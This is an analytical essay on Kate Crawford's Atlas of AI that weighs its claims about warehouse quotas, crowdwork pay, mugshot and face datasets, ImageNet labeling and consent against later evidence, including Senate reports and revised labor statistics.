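# Kate Crawford's Atlas of AI on labor, data extraction and classification

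## What is Atlas of AI, and what does it mean by calling AI extractive?

*Atlas of AI: Power, Politics, and the Planetary Costs of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by the researcher Kate Crawford, is a book about what goes into AI and whom it harms. Crawford argues that AI is an extractive industry. Companies build it from minerals, energy, cheap labor and enormous amounts of data (p. 15), and the resulting systems mainly serve the firms and states that already hold power (p. 8). The book's six chapters and conclusion range from a lithium mine in Nevada to the files of American intelligence agencies. Three of the chapters are about people. "Labor" covers those who do the work behind AI systems or work under their supervision, "Data" covers those whose faces and words become training material, and "Classification" covers those whom the systems sort into categories.

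Crawford draws on law, political philosophy, and science and technology studies, the field that examines how science and machines take shape in society. According to her own biography, in 2026 she is a professor at the University of Southern California and holds a visiting chair in AI and Justice at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris. She co-founded the AI Now Institute at New York University and a group on fairness and accountability at Microsoft Research. She was still a Microsoft researcher when the book came out, so she criticizes the large technology companies partly as an insider.

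The book grew out of two earlier projects. *Anatomy of an AI System* (2018), which Crawford made with Vladan Joler, is a diagram of the full life cycle of one Amazon Echo smart speaker. In the book she applies the same approach to a whole industry. Joler also designed the book's cover and chapter illustrations. *Excavating AI*, which she published with the artist Trevor Paglen, is an essay on the picture collections that developers use to train image recognition. Her explanation of machine learning in the book repeats a passage of that essay almost word for word.

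Crawford chose the form of an atlas because an atlas collects maps of very different scales and always has a point of view (pp. 9–11). For the book, she drove to the lithium ponds at Silver Peak, Nevada, toured an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey, looked through the arrest photographs that a federal agency offers for testing face recognition, and saw nearly five hundred skulls from a nineteenth-century collection in Philadelphia. She builds a history around each visit. Fritzell points out in a review of *The Atlas of AI* that the book is not a technical manual. Crawford also says that it is not an ethnography of any one community (p. 15), and that her view leans toward the United States and other Western centers of power (p. 13).

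A visit can establish that something exists and what it looks like, but not how common it is. In the warehouse, Crawford saw workers in knee braces and wrist guards while a company guide led her around (p. 54), but estimating the injury rate would require other evidence.

### How a system learns from examples

Crawford writes about data and labels mostly in relation to supervised machine learning, in which a system learns from examples labeled with the right answer. She illustrates this with a program that tells pictures of apples from pictures of oranges (pp. 96–97).

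A developer first collects examples, often thousands or millions of images from the web. People then label each image, here as "apple" or "orange". Developers treat these labels as "ground truth", the correct answers they will judge the system against. During training, an algorithm goes through the labeled images and adjusts a statistical model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The developer then tests the model on images it was not trained on and counts how many it classifies correctly. A collection that many research groups use for testing, so that they can compare scores, is called a benchmark. The best-known contest of this kind used ImageNet, a dataset of more than 14 million web images.

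If every apple in the training images is red, Crawford writes, the system may infer that all apples are red, and it will then not recognize a green apple as an apple (p. 97). She calls this an inductive inference, a general guess from the available cases, as opposed to a deduction, which follows from its premises.

Testing may not catch the mistake. If the developer takes a hundred test images from the same collection, all the apples will be red and the system can score perfectly. In an orchard where half the apples are green, a system that misses every green one finds only half the fruit. A real network might not miss them all, depending on which features it relies on. It must assign one of its two labels to a green apple, and the stem or outline might still lead it to choose "apple". The example is still a sound warning, because the collection has no green apples and more training on the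 same images won't change that.

Developers used the recipe for image recognition in the 2010s. Developers of large language models instead start by training a model to predict the next word in a huge body of text, so the text itself provides the right answers. People later write sample responses and rate the model's output. Both methods require people's pictures or words and people's labor, which Crawford says the industry extracts.

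### What extraction means

The term "extractive" comes from mining. Crawford writes that mine owners profit "only because the costs must be sustained by others" (p. 26). Those costs, which economists would call externalities, include ruined land and water, the illness and death of miners, and the loss to communities that have to move. She supports this by citing Georgius Agricola, who wrote in 1555 that mining does more harm than its metals are worth. He is a poor choice because he was reciting the case of mining's opponents, which he went on to answer, but her definition does not depend on him. It has two parts, taking something and shifting the costs to others, and she holds that both apply to AI in ways "both literal and metaphorical" (p. 31).

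"Labor" describes how effort and time are taken from workers, from the warehouse staff who must keep up with Amazon's rate to the people who label images online for a few cents a task. "Data" describes the taking of personal material, such as faces and emails, as raw input for AI systems, usually without the person's agreement. Crawford says the logic that shaped the industry's relation to the earth and to labor also governs its use of data (p. 95). "Classification" is about the power to name people. Whoever designs the categories decides "which differences make a difference" (p. 132), and the people in the pictures have no say. Following the philosopher Ian Hacking, Crawford compares this with empires that sorted conquered populations into kinds (p. 147).

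The mining comparison fits some of these three cases better than others. It is fairly close for labor, where a worker's hours and health do get used up. Copying a photograph leaves the original in place, but its owner loses control over its use, which is a real loss but a different kind from a stripped hillside. Crawford herself objects to slogans like "data is the new oil" because they make something personal sound inert and ownerless (p. 113), so it is a little awkward that "extraction" draws on the same picture. Her defense would be that people who talk of data as oil seldom mention the harm oil does, while she uses the metaphor to discuss harm.

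The term "extractive" fits the classification of people least well, because a label is imposed on a person rather than taken from them. Crawford connects classification to extraction through the data, since the categories are applied to images that developers gathered without regard for the people and places they came from (p. 143). That makes classification a second wrong that builds on the first. It also means that evidence of extraction in one chapter does not establish it in the next. Each chapter needs its own evidence of who was harmed and whether they consented.

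### How much counts as AI

Crawford uses "AI" unusually broadly, to mean a "massive industrial formation that includes politics, labor, culture, and capital", and reserves "machine learning" for the technical methods (p. 9). By this definition, a data center, an investor, a labeling contractor and a warehouse shift can all be parts of AI.

The obvious objection is that this covers a lot of ordinary management software and some very old industrial practice. Crawford's own examples support the objection. The workplace tools she describes include badge readers and fingerprint time clocks (p. 76), and she concedes that some monitoring products are only "simplistic algorithmic systems" (p. 63). She spends two pages on TrueTime, a protocol Google uses to synchronize its servers' clocks (pp. 78–79), which involves no learning from data. She describes the arrival of AI at work as "a return to older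 practices of industrial labor exploitation" (p. 58), and algorithmic monitoring as the latest in a long line of factory technologies (p. 85). If a supervisor with a stopwatch could drive workers just as hard in 1900, it is fair to ask what the word "AI" adds.

Brown (2025), in *Ethics and AI Classification*, notices the same problem in Crawford's chapter on categories, where some of the faults she finds seem to belong to any act of classifying, with or without a computer. Brown answers that AI adds an air of objectivity, because technical processes that outsiders cannot inspect hide the choices of particular teams and companies and make the categories look like facts of nature.

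Crawford defines AI this broadly because, she argues, every definition affects what people pay attention to (pp. 7–8). If AI is a set of algorithms, people measure technical progress and leave out energy use and working conditions. If AI means agents that take the best possible action, as in the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, the definition already suggests that such systems deserve trust in hospitals and criminal courts. She also identifies one change at work, which is that employers can now record bodily data and tiny movements they could not capture before (p. 59).

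This is a good reason to study the whole industry. The wide definition suits the question of what that industry consumes, but it is much less useful for establishing cause and effect. To show that AI makes a warehouse job worse, one has to show that the job would improve if the employer replaced the learned model with a spreadsheet, or with a foreman who keeps paper records. The difference also matters for remedies, because a legal limit on work quotas protects people in all of these workplaces, while a law about machine learning protects only those in the workplace that uses a learned model.

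### "Neither artificial nor intelligent"

The book's best-known line, that AI is "neither artificial nor intelligent" (pp. 8, 69), is similarly loose. It combines a point about AI's inputs with a point about its ability, and one can be right without the other. Jansen and Pooley used the line as the title of their review, *Neither Artificial nor Intelligent*.

Crawford points to AI's inputs to show that it is a material thing that people make and maintain. On page 69 she lists some of these people: miners, assembly-line workers, outsourced programmers, crowdworkers, and ordinary web users who label street scenes for Google to prove that they are human. All of this is true, but it is odd to express it by saying that AI is not artificial. "Artificial" normally means made by people, and a machine that people build from lithium and copper is artificial in that sense. Crawford is really denying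 that AI is immaterial or runs by itself.

Crawford's point about ability is weaker. She mainly argues that AI systems cannot "discern anything without extensive, computationally intensive training" or rules and rewards that somebody has set in advance (p. 8). This explains where an ability comes from but doesn't show that it is missing, just as a surgeon's years of medical school don't show that she can't operate. Crawford grants elsewhere that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, beat a human grandmaster, and she explains the win as "statistical analysis at scale" (p. 215), but that too describes the method and doesn't change the result.

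As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved well-known open problems in mathematics. This is strong evidence against the claim that AI is "not intelligent", if the claim is about what the systems can do, but it doesn't affect the point about minerals, labor and data.

Crawford has a better argument about intelligence, which concerns what people are willing to count as intelligence. She opens the book with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic around 1900 but was in fact picking up tiny cues from its questioners' posture and breathing. As *MIT Technology Review* (2021) explained, AI researchers tell the story as a warning to measure a system properly, while Crawford uses it to point out that Hans was reading people with great skill, which the audience ignored because it was looking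 for arithmetic. Her practical worry is "automation bias", which she described in an interview with Dingdingding as the tendency to accept a machine's decision more readily than a person's, even after the machine has proved wrong. Better systems probably make this worry more pressing, because people have more reason to defer to them.

### How reviewers received the book

Reviews were mostly favorable. Cugurullo (2022), writing in the journal *Tecnoscienza*, admired the storytelling, the plain language and the way Crawford connects fields that seldom meet. He noted in passing that her chapter on emotion recognition treats affect and emotion as the same thing, which some scholars of science and technology do not. Cugurullo comes away with a picture of a technology that has got out of control and might end societies as we know them. Crawford rejects stories of that kind, though he does not mention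 the disagreement. She argues that fear of an all-powerful machine and faith in an all-purpose one both locate power in the technology and distract from the people who own it (pp. 214–215). She may be too quick to dismiss the fear, since a handful of companies can own a system and still find it hard to control.

In *Nature*, Virginia Dignum called the book "meticulously researched and superbly written", and Michael Spezio, in *Science*, found it "timely and urgent". Both remarks appear among the endorsements on Crawford's website, so they are good evidence that two leading journals welcomed the book, but we can learn little from them about any doubts the reviewers had.

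In *Thinking AI with a hammer*, a review for the journal *AI and Ethics*, Resseguier (2021) called the book a great contribution. She picked out its most demanding conclusion, that efforts to reduce the harms of AI can work only if people also "challenge the structures of power that AI currently reinforces" (p. 227).

Brown thinks Crawford never quite decides whether anything short of that would help. Brown finds five arguments in her chapter on classification. Three leave room for a remedy, which could be more careful categories, a more just society, or no longer treating people like objects. The other two leave none, since one holds that dividing people up is always an exercise of power and the other that a technical outlook distorts whatever it sorts. Brown believes Crawford defends the argument from power most firmly, and sees some value in her indecision because it brings the rival assumptions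 into the open. The question has practical consequences for anyone who maintains a dataset, because some passages in the chapter support deleting slurs from the labels as a real improvement, while others suggest that the whole dataset should be withdrawn.

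## What does the book say about warehouse workers and crowdworkers, and does the evidence support it?

In "Labor" (pp. 53–87), Crawford asks how employers have come to treat people like robots, rather than whether robots will replace people, which is the focus of most public argument about automation (pp. 56–57). Her account of Amazon's warehouses holds up well, except on how much of what she describes is due to AI. Her argument about crowdwork, small tasks that people do online for pay, has held up less consistently, and one of the chapter's most striking statistics was out of date before the book was published.

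### Time discipline

Crawford builds her history on the historian E. P. Thompson's idea of time discipline, which describes how early factories taught people to work by the clock, with fines, time sheets and close oversight (p. 60). In the 1780s Samuel Bentham, an English engineer working in Russia, designed a round "inspection house" in which supervisors on a raised platform could see every worker. His brother Jeremy turned the design into the panopticon, a model prison. On the sugar plantations of the Americas, overseers watched enslaved people constantly and enforced the pace of work with extreme violence (p. 62). Charles Babbage, who designed the first mechanical computer, saw the factory as a calculating machine whose workers were its least reliable part (pp. 70–71). Later in the nineteenth century Frederick Winslow Taylor broke jobs into single movements and timed each one with a stopwatch.

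Crawford ends this history with Google's TrueTime, which she calls a "proprietary form of time" and compares to the private time that railroads once kept (pp. 79–80). This is the weakest example in the history, because TrueTime keeps a database in order across data centers and isn't used to time workers' shifts. Bentham and Taylor are much closer precedents for the modern warehouse, since both watched people to control how they worked.

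### How the rate works

At Amazon's warehouse in Robbinsville, New Jersey, Crawford found time clocks in the break rooms and ten-hour shifts in which workers were allowed fifteen minutes off task (p. 53). The vending machines stocked painkillers. Workers had complained on a whiteboard that reaching for containers stacked too high was injuring them, and Crawford's guide said Amazon was lowering the conveyor belt in places (p. 83).

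The pace comes from "the rate", the productivity target each worker must meet. The most detailed description of it is in *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate's labor committee (HELP) under Bernie Sanders. The staff spent eighteen months on the report, interviewed 135 people (mostly current and former workers), and obtained 285 documents from Amazon.

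Amazon sets an expected number of units per hour, which varies with the job, the building and the season. Workers in buildings with robots reported targets of up to 350 items an hour for stowing goods on shelves and up to 450 for picking them. People who seal small packages by machine had to do 600 an hour, which is one every six seconds, or 5,400 in a ten-hour shift with an hour's break.

A worker logs on by scanning a badge and then scans every item, so the system records how many items the worker has handled and the time between them. A timer on the workstation screen restarts with each scan. One man had to average 13 seconds or less over his whole shift, and restroom trips counted against him. The system also adds up idle time. In one case from Amazon's own records, an employee explained 48 idle minutes by several restroom trips. His manager excused 14 minutes and gave him a written warning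 for the other 34.

Every week Amazon compares people who do the same job in the same building, and it may discipline the slowest five percent. Repeated write-ups lead to dismissal, although Amazon told the Senate HELP Committee that this rarely happens. In 2020 the system flagged people only if they were also working at less than half the expected rate, but the committee could not establish whether that condition still applied. Without it, some workers could always be disciplined, however hard everyone worked.

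Crawford writes that executives and engineers in Seattle decide the rate (p. 85). In its reply to the Senate report, Amazon said that it bases expectations on what the team at each site achieves in a given week, adjusted for factors such as the season, and so asks only for what most workers already do. Both accounts can be true, since a head office can write a formula that uses local results. Such a target can also creep upward, because people who hurry this week to avoid a write-up raise the standard for next week.

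Abdi Muse, who directs a Minneapolis organization for East African workers, told Crawford that Amazon's representatives would negotiate about other complaints but not about the rate. "The rate is our business model," he recalled them saying (p. 85). This is one side's memory, and Crawford does not give Amazon's version. Amazon's internal papers do show that its leaders rejected safety proposals for a similar reason.

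### Does the pace injure people?

Amazon has to report its injuries to the federal workplace safety regulator, so the basic numbers do not depend on testimony. The Senate HELP Committee calculated these injury rates from the company's filings and compared them with the government's averages for large warehouses.

| Year | Amazon warehouses: injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers | All US warehouses with 1,000 or more employees |
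|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9.01 | 5.8 |
| 2020 | 6.59 | 5.5 |
| 2021 | 7.64 | 6.7 |
| 2022 | 6.97 | 6.8 |
| 2023 | 6.54 | 5.4 |

Amazon prefers this comparison because its warehouses have 1,400 employees on average. But Amazon runs 168 of the country's 255 warehouses of that size, so the comparison is largely with its own warehouses. The average rate for warehouses of all sizes in 2023 was 4.8, and the committee's staff found that Amazon's rate was nearly double that of all other companies' warehouses every year from 2017 to 2023. The fairest comparison would be with other companies' large warehouses, but Amazon's record looks poor in both its own comparison and the committee's.

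Amazon also correctly points out that its injury rate fell by 28 percent between 2019 and 2023. But 2019 was an unusually bad year, with a rate 24 percent higher than in 2017, and nearly all of the improvement came in 2020, as the table shows. The company adds that deliveries got faster while injuries fell, and it credits the faster deliveries to keeping goods closer to customers. If that is the reason, delivery speed is a poor measure of how fast a picker has to move.

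In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, Amazon stopped disciplining workers for slow work and gave them unlimited unpaid time off for about two months. An internal team called Project Soteria studied the results and concluded that both changes reduced injuries. It also found that in some buildings, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first write-up for speed. The team asked to keep the changes. Senior leaders refused and asked for ideas that would not hurt productivity, according to documents that the Senate HELP Committee obtained. Discipline returned in October 2020, and the injury rate rose in 2021.

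In 2022 the Soteria team proposed a gap of 10 to 15 seconds before a robot brought the next set of shelves to a worker. Amazon had a second team, Core AI, check the analysis. Core AI reported that people who worked faster got hurt less, and suggested that slower workers might be more prone to injury, which it called "frailty". Amazon now describes Soteria as unsound and says it never used the work.

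Neither study settles what happens to the same worker when the target goes up. The pandemic changed many things about warehouses at once, so Soteria could easily have credited the pause in discipline with an effect that had other causes. Core AI compared fast workers with slow ones, could not follow anyone over time, and had no data on their targets. In its data, someone who slows down because of a sore shoulder and then reports an injury looks like a slow worker who got hurt.

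In a small trial at a Washington warehouse in 2021, musculoskeletal injuries fell by half when pickers spent at least a quarter of their shift on a different job. Their average pace dropped from 300 items an hour to 260 at first, then rose above 300. This suggests that repetition harms workers, but the trial covered only one building for about three months.

Amazon also has a court ruling in its favor. After six weeks of testimony, a judge in Washington State threw out the state's safety citations and ruled that regulators had not shown the pace of work to be hazardous, a decision that survived an appeal. The ruling is a reason to treat the link between speed and injury as likely rather than proven, though the judge found only that the state had failed to prove its case, not that the pace was safe.

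### How much of the pressure comes from machine learning?

The rate seems to depend very little on machine learning. A counter, a timer and a ranked list are enough to enforce it, and none of them has to learn from data. Crawford does describe a machine-learning algorithm that chooses the box for each product (p. 56), but it has no direct bearing on anyone's quota. The robots affect the pace of work more, because they bring shelves to the worker one after another and remove the pauses that walking used to provide. Software can also reduce the physical strain. Amazon says that algorithms which steer workers to shelves between mid-thigh and shoulder height cut the forces on the lower back by an average of 5 percent.

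Cheon and Erickson (2025), in *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, show that the tracking is patchy. Cheon followed three online communities of Amazon warehouse workers for two years from September 2020 and interviewed 16 people from 16 warehouses in 12 states. Scanners record picking, packing and stowing but not tasks such as restocking a station or carrying empty containers, so managers or workers enter that time by hand. One woman assumed that a computer tracked everything until she changed jobs, noticed that nobody was scanning her badge, and asked. Cheon never entered a warehouse for the study, and she found her interviewees on forums, where people with complaints may be overrepresented, but neither limit casts much doubt on a description of how scanners work.

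Crawford's statement that employers now monitor work "down to the last micromovement" (p. 59) is therefore too strong for Amazon. When the company wants that level of detail, it sometimes has a person watch. For one audit form in the Senate report, a low-level manager watches whether a packer takes less than a second to read the screen. This resembles Taylor's method, but Taylor could time only a few people for a study. Scanners extend the timing to everyone, all day, at almost no extra cost.

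Cheon and Erickson also complicate Crawford's picture of how workers respond. The people they interviewed had "tricks" for handling the system, most of which kept the rate up and so served management as well. The two researchers compare this with the sociologist Michael Burawoy's factory study, in which machine operators made a game of beating their quotas, which helped them through a dull day and earned more for the company.

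By December 2024, four states required warehouse employers to tell workers their quotas and the penalties for missing them, according to the Senate HELP Committee. In June of that year, California fined Amazon nearly $6 million in a case about quotas, though the company maintained that it has no "fixed quotas". A federal bill on quotas went before Congress twice in 2024. *Senator Markey Statement on Senate HELP Committee Report* (Office of Senator Markey, 2024) describes the bill as a ban on dangerous speed quotas. It would also outlaw any quota that keeps people from using the bathroom.

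### Crowdwork and fauxtomation

The other Amazon workplace in the chapter is Mechanical Turk, a platform that opened in 2005. Amazon built it after its software failed to spot duplicate product pages and its engineers turned to people instead (p. 68). Clients post thousands of tiny jobs, such as labeling a picture, and people anywhere do them for a small fee each. The platform is named after a chess-playing "automaton" of 1770 that had a human player hidden inside.

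Crawford borrows the writer Astra Taylor's word "fauxtomation" for work that looks automated but that people still do. One of Taylor's examples is supermarket self-checkout, where customers do the cashier's job without pay (p. 66). Another example is x.ai, a scheduling start-up unrelated to Elon Musk's xAI. It sold an AI assistant called Amy, but contract workers checked and rewrote Amy's emails in shifts of up to fourteen hours (p. 65).

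She treats these cases as similar to data labeling, but they raise different problems. Amy's customers were deceived, because they did not know that strangers were reading their mail. Labeling street scenes for a training dataset deceives nobody, and the finished system may run without the labelers. Labelers can complain about their pay and the lack of credit, and both complaints would stand even if every company were completely open about using labelers.

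On pay, Crawford relies on a survey of 3,500 crowdworkers in 75 countries by the United Nations' International Labour Organization. A substantial number earned less than their local minimum wage, although most were highly educated (p. 64). *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara et al., 2018) covers 3.8 million recorded tasks by 2,676 workers and reports a median wage of about $2 an hour. *Is It Ethical to Use Mechanical Turk for Behavioral Research?* (Moss et al., 2023) gives a more favorable account, based on a survey of about 4,000 American workers, who said that it was possible to earn more than $9 an hour and that they valued the flexibility.

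These results conflict less than they seem to, because Hara's team logged what people did, while Moss's team asked Americans what a person could make. An experienced worker who picks tasks carefully may well earn $9 an hour while the typical worker earns $2. The evidence of low pay still holds, but it would be wrong to assume that everyone on the platform feels exploited.

### The 94 percent figure

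To show how insecure work has become, Crawford writes that 94 percent of new American jobs between 2005 and 2015 were "alternative work", meaning jobs outside full-time, salaried employment (p. 71). The figure goes back to the economists Lawrence Katz and Alan Krueger. Their 2019 paper, *The Rise and Nature of Alternative Work Arrangements in the United States*, puts the share of workers in temporary, on-call, contract or freelance jobs at 10.7 percent in 2005 and "possibly as high as 15.8%" in 2015.

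Katz and Krueger (2019), in *Understanding Trends in Alternative Work Arrangements in the United States*, lowered their estimate of the rise in the share from five percentage points to one or two. A government survey in 2017 had found almost no change since 2005, and when they looked for the reason, they found that their own sample had too many people with several jobs, among other problems. Route Fifty (2019) reported the revision that January, two years before *Atlas of AI* came out.

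The 94 percent statistic should not be repeated, because a smaller rise in the share of workers in alternative jobs would greatly reduce it. The United States had roughly 140 million workers in 2005 and 149 million in 2015, a gain of 9 million. If the alternative share went from 10.7 to 15.8 percent, such jobs grew by about 8.5 million and account for nearly all of the gain. If it rose by only one or two points, they grew by 2.5 to 4 million, or between a quarter and just under half of the gain. Even the original figure described net growth, not "all new American jobs created", and the category leaves out ordinary part-time jobs and includes freelancers who work full time.

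### Is hidden human work still "a core logic"?

Crawford's claim that hidden human work is "a core logic of how AI works" holds only "until there is another way" to build large systems (pp. 65–66). By 2026 developers have found other ways to do part of this work. They first train language models on text that nobody labeled, and in some of the later training a model can replace the human judge. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues (2022) had a model criticize and rank answers according to written principles, which replaced human labels for harmful content, though they still used people's ratings of helpfulness. In mathematics and programming, software can often check an answer by itself.

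The AI industry still depends on human judgment, as Crawford argued, but pay for that work now varies widely. In 2023 *TIME* reported that Kenyan workers who labeled abusive text for OpenAI took home less than $2 an hour. In 2025 Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to train AI models, said its contractors averaged more than $85 an hour. So the industry does not always depend on cheap labor, and her description fits the Kenyan labelers far better than it fits a lawyer who grades a model's legal reasoning.

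On June 12, 2026, the International Labour Conference adopted Convention No. 193, the first global treaty on platform work, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions. The United States voted against it. Human Rights Watch explained in *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) that the treaty covers crowdwork such as online data labeling and content moderation, as well as taxis and deliveries. It gives workers the right to a written explanation and a review, with human involvement, when they lose pay or their account because of an automated decision. Governments must still decide whether to ratify it, as Ius Laboris noted in *ILO adopts global standard on platform work* (2026), and delegates ran out of time to finish the detailed guidance meant to accompany it. The treaty guarantees a minimum wage only to employees, and governments need only consider one for self-employed labelers.

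## How did mugshots and personal photographs become training data, and what limits apply now?

The people Crawford describes in "Data" (pp. 89–121) never worked for the AI industry, and most never learned that it had used their data. Her examples are mostly sound, but she overstates what investigators found about the Duke University dataset and suggests that consent was more common before the web than it was. Legislators and courts have set some limits since 2021, but these cover chatbots and image generators better than the face datasets she wrote about.

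### Photographs of the dead

The chapter opens with Special Database 32, a set of police mugshots that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, offers to face recognition researchers. The FBI supplied the pictures. Everyone in them is dead, and the database exists because police had photographed many of them more than once. Crawford describes a woman who grows older from picture to picture and looks injured in the last one (p. 89).

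Crawford says that the MEDS-II database holds "thousands of photographs" (p. 91), which is too high. *NIST Special Database 32 Multiple Encounter Dataset II (MEDS-II) Data Description Document* (Founds, Orlans and colleagues, 2011) reports 1,309 images of 518 people.

Repeat arrests make the pictures useful. To test whether a program can recognize a face, a tester needs two photographs of the same person from different days. The program should match those two and reject pairs that show different people. If a person has n suitable photographs, they form n(n − 1)/2 matching pairs, so the person with the most, 18, accounts for 153 of the database's 2,208 matching pairs. Another 262 people have only one front-facing picture each and account for none.

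Crawford calls this change a "shift from image to infrastructure" (p. 93). A mugshot starts as a record of one person, but in the database it matters only as part of a mass, and a tester could swap it for another without much effect. The person's history is left out, including whether they were ever convicted. Even injuries become a technical matter, since the documentation notes that wounds and bandages are hard to interpret without a "clean" picture for comparison (pp. 92–93). Crawford's description is good, except that the tester still has to know which pictures show the same person.

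That exception weakens a comparison Crawford draws with the history of police photography. Alphonse Bertillon, who invented the mugshot, wanted to identify repeat offenders, while the eugenicist Francis Galton blended prisoners' portraits to find a "criminal type". Crawford treats training on mugshots as a continuation of Galton's work (pp. 91–92), but matching two pictures of one person serves Bertillon's purpose. A study that tried to infer "criminal tendency" from faces, using another NIST mugshot collection, Special Database 18, is closer to Galton's work. The publisher retracted it because the researchers had not sought ethics approval, as Keegan reported in *Special Database 18*, a 2023 article for *The Markup*.

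In this chapter, Crawford also tends to merge testing, which only measures a model, with training, which changes it. She first describes the mugshots as a way to test algorithms (p. 92) and then says that systems train on "images like these every day" (p. 94). NIST calls Database 32 a "test corpus", and 1,309 pictures are far too few to train a modern face recognizer from scratch. In practice the distinction is less strict, since NIST lists "system training and testing" among the uses of Database 18.

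Whether photographs are used for training or testing hardly matters to the people in them, because nobody asked them in either case. It matters for arguments about bias because a skewed training set can make a model worse at recognizing some faces, while a skewed test set only makes the model's score misleading. Database 32 is skewed. Black people appear in 47.5 percent of its photographs but make up 12.6 percent of the US population, according to research by Nikki Stevens, Jacqueline Wernimont and Os Keyes that Biometric Update summarized in *Researchers say NIST biometric datasets include images of vulnerable individuals*. NIST replied that other agencies collect its test data for their own purposes and that it follows the rules on human subjects.

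### When did consent end?

Crawford dates the shift away from consent to the early twenty-first century (p. 109). These are her main examples, with her figures.

| Collection | Period | Contents | Did people agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM speech research | Mid-1980s | 100 million words from legal depositions | Not to this use |
| FERET, a US military face dataset | From 1993 | 14,126 portraits of more than 1,000 people | Yes, with signed releases |
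| ImageNet | 2009 | Over 14 million web images | No |
| University of Colorado, Colorado Springs | 2010s | Covert photographs of over 1,700 students and staff | No |
| Duke University | 2010s | Footage of over 2,000 students | No |
| Microsoft's MS-Celeb | 2016 | About 10 million photographs of 100,000 people | No |

IBM's researchers had given up on teaching computers grammar and instead counted which words tend to occur together, but they could not find enough digital text. They tried technical manuals, children's novels and laser patents. Then an antitrust suit against IBM, with almost a thousand witnesses, gave them the text they needed, because the company had put all the depositions onto punch cards (p. 101). Similarly, after the energy company Enron collapsed, a federal regulator seized the emails of 158 employees and put them online, and thousands of academic papers now cite them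 (p. 102).

The witnesses and the Enron staff never agreed to become training data. The FBI also gave NIST the pictures in Database 18 in the 1990s, the same decade as FERET, so FERET looks more like an exception than the normal practice of its time. Its researchers needed people to sit for a photographer at George Mason University and turn their heads on request, which is hard to do without asking. Once millions of portraits were online, or a camera could film a campus path, researchers no longer had to meet the people they studied. Crawford is right that the web enormously expanded collection without consent. MS-Celeb included well-known critics of surveillance, including Shoshana Zuboff (p. 110).

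### How ImageNet was built

Fei-Fei Li began planning ImageNet in 2006. Her team took its categories from WordNet, a database of English words organized by meaning, and entered them as queries in image search engines. The engines returned many wrong pictures, so people had to check the results. Li first thought of paying students $10 an hour to find images by hand, but realized this would take more than ninety years. Then a student showed her Mechanical Turk (p. 108).

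Crawford writes that the crowdworkers sorted about fifty images a minute into thousands of categories, or one every 1.2 seconds. Jia Deng and colleagues explained in their 2009 paper on ImageNet that workers saw a batch of candidate images with the definition of one category and picked out the ones that fit. They did not have to choose among 20,000 categories, which would be impossible in 1.2 seconds. At that rate, a single pass through the final 14 million images would take one person about 4,700 hours, or a little over two years of full-time work. The real total was much higher, because several people voted on each image and workers also had to look at the candidates they rejected.

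This design was fast and cheap, but it gave workers no way to question a category, even one of the slurs in ImageNet's Person branch.

### Why the field accepted it

Crawford partly blames language such as the slogan that data is the new oil. She cites Luke Stark and Anna Lauren Hoffmann's argument that colonial powers spent centuries describing what they took as a natural resource waiting to be discovered (p. 113). Such language probably made data collection easier to defend, but it can't have started the practice. Robert Mercer of IBM declared in 1985 that "There's no data like more data" (p. 101), two decades before anyone used the oil slogan. His reason was practical, since larger collections made his group's models more accurate.

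Ethics review is also part of Crawford's explanation. The boards that review human-subjects research at American universities developed around medical and psychological experiments, in which a researcher does something to a person. Someone who downloads a public dataset has no contact with the people in it, so boards have usually treated such work as low risk (pp. 115–116).

Released data can still put people at risk. In 2013 New York City's taxi regulator released records of 173 million rides with the drivers' medallion numbers disguised. Researchers quickly undid the disguise and could infer drivers' home addresses and yearly incomes. The records also suggested which drivers were devout Muslims, because those drivers stopped at prayer times (pp. 110–111).

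Public records can also be wrong. One research team used labels assigned by the Los Angeles police to train a neural network to classify crimes as gang-related or not, based on the weapon, the number of suspects, the neighborhood and the location. Crawford cites CalGang, a different database that police across California use, to show how unreliable gang records can be. The state auditor found that 23 percent of the CalGang records it reviewed lacked adequate support. The database also listed 42 infants, 28 of them for "admitting to being gang members" (p. 116).

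The audit does not show how accurate the Los Angeles labels were. If they contained similar mistakes, a test against the same labels would not reveal them, just as a test on only red apples would not show how a system handles green ones.

More review would help only if researchers followed its terms. Duke's filming fell under the university's review board, which called it a "significant deviation" from acceptable practice (p. 110). *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) notes that one of the dataset's creators apologized in 2019 for violating the board's guidelines.

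### The case for open datasets

Both companies and university researchers collected faces. Harvey notes in *Origins and Endpoints* that Google reportedly had an internal collection of over 200 million images and Facebook one of over 500 million. Academics could use neither, so they gathered their own. If they had not, the companies would still have had their collections, and outsiders would have had much less to study.

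Prabhu and Birhane, some of the strongest critics of these datasets, credit ImageNet in *Large image datasets* (2020) with at least allowing examination, unlike secret collections. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe go further in *Multimodal datasets* (2021), where they call closing datasets after an audit "often a step backwards" because it leaves the underlying problems unaddressed. Crawford, who could not have written this chapter without access to the mugshots, has joined Paglen in asking for ways to preserve troubling datasets for study without causing more harm.

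Developers also need varied faces to find errors. In *Gender Shades* (2018), which Crawford calls groundbreaking (p. 131), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that classify people's gender. The error rate reached 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. The test used pictures of only 1,270 people, all members of parliament in six countries. The need to detect bias is therefore a good argument for a small, carefully chosen test set but a much weaker one for ten million scraped photographs. Correcting the errors may take far more data, which was IBM's reason for building Diversity in Faces.

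### What withdrawal achieves

Microsoft and Duke took their datasets offline in April 2019. Microsoft said only that "the research challenge is over". Peng and colleagues later analyzed 946 papers that cited MS-Celeb, the Duke data, an older face dataset called Labeled Faces in the Wild, or versions derived from them. In a 20 percent sample, they found 54 uses of MS-Celeb and 73 of the Duke data in papers published in 2020, so the full numbers are probably about five times as high.

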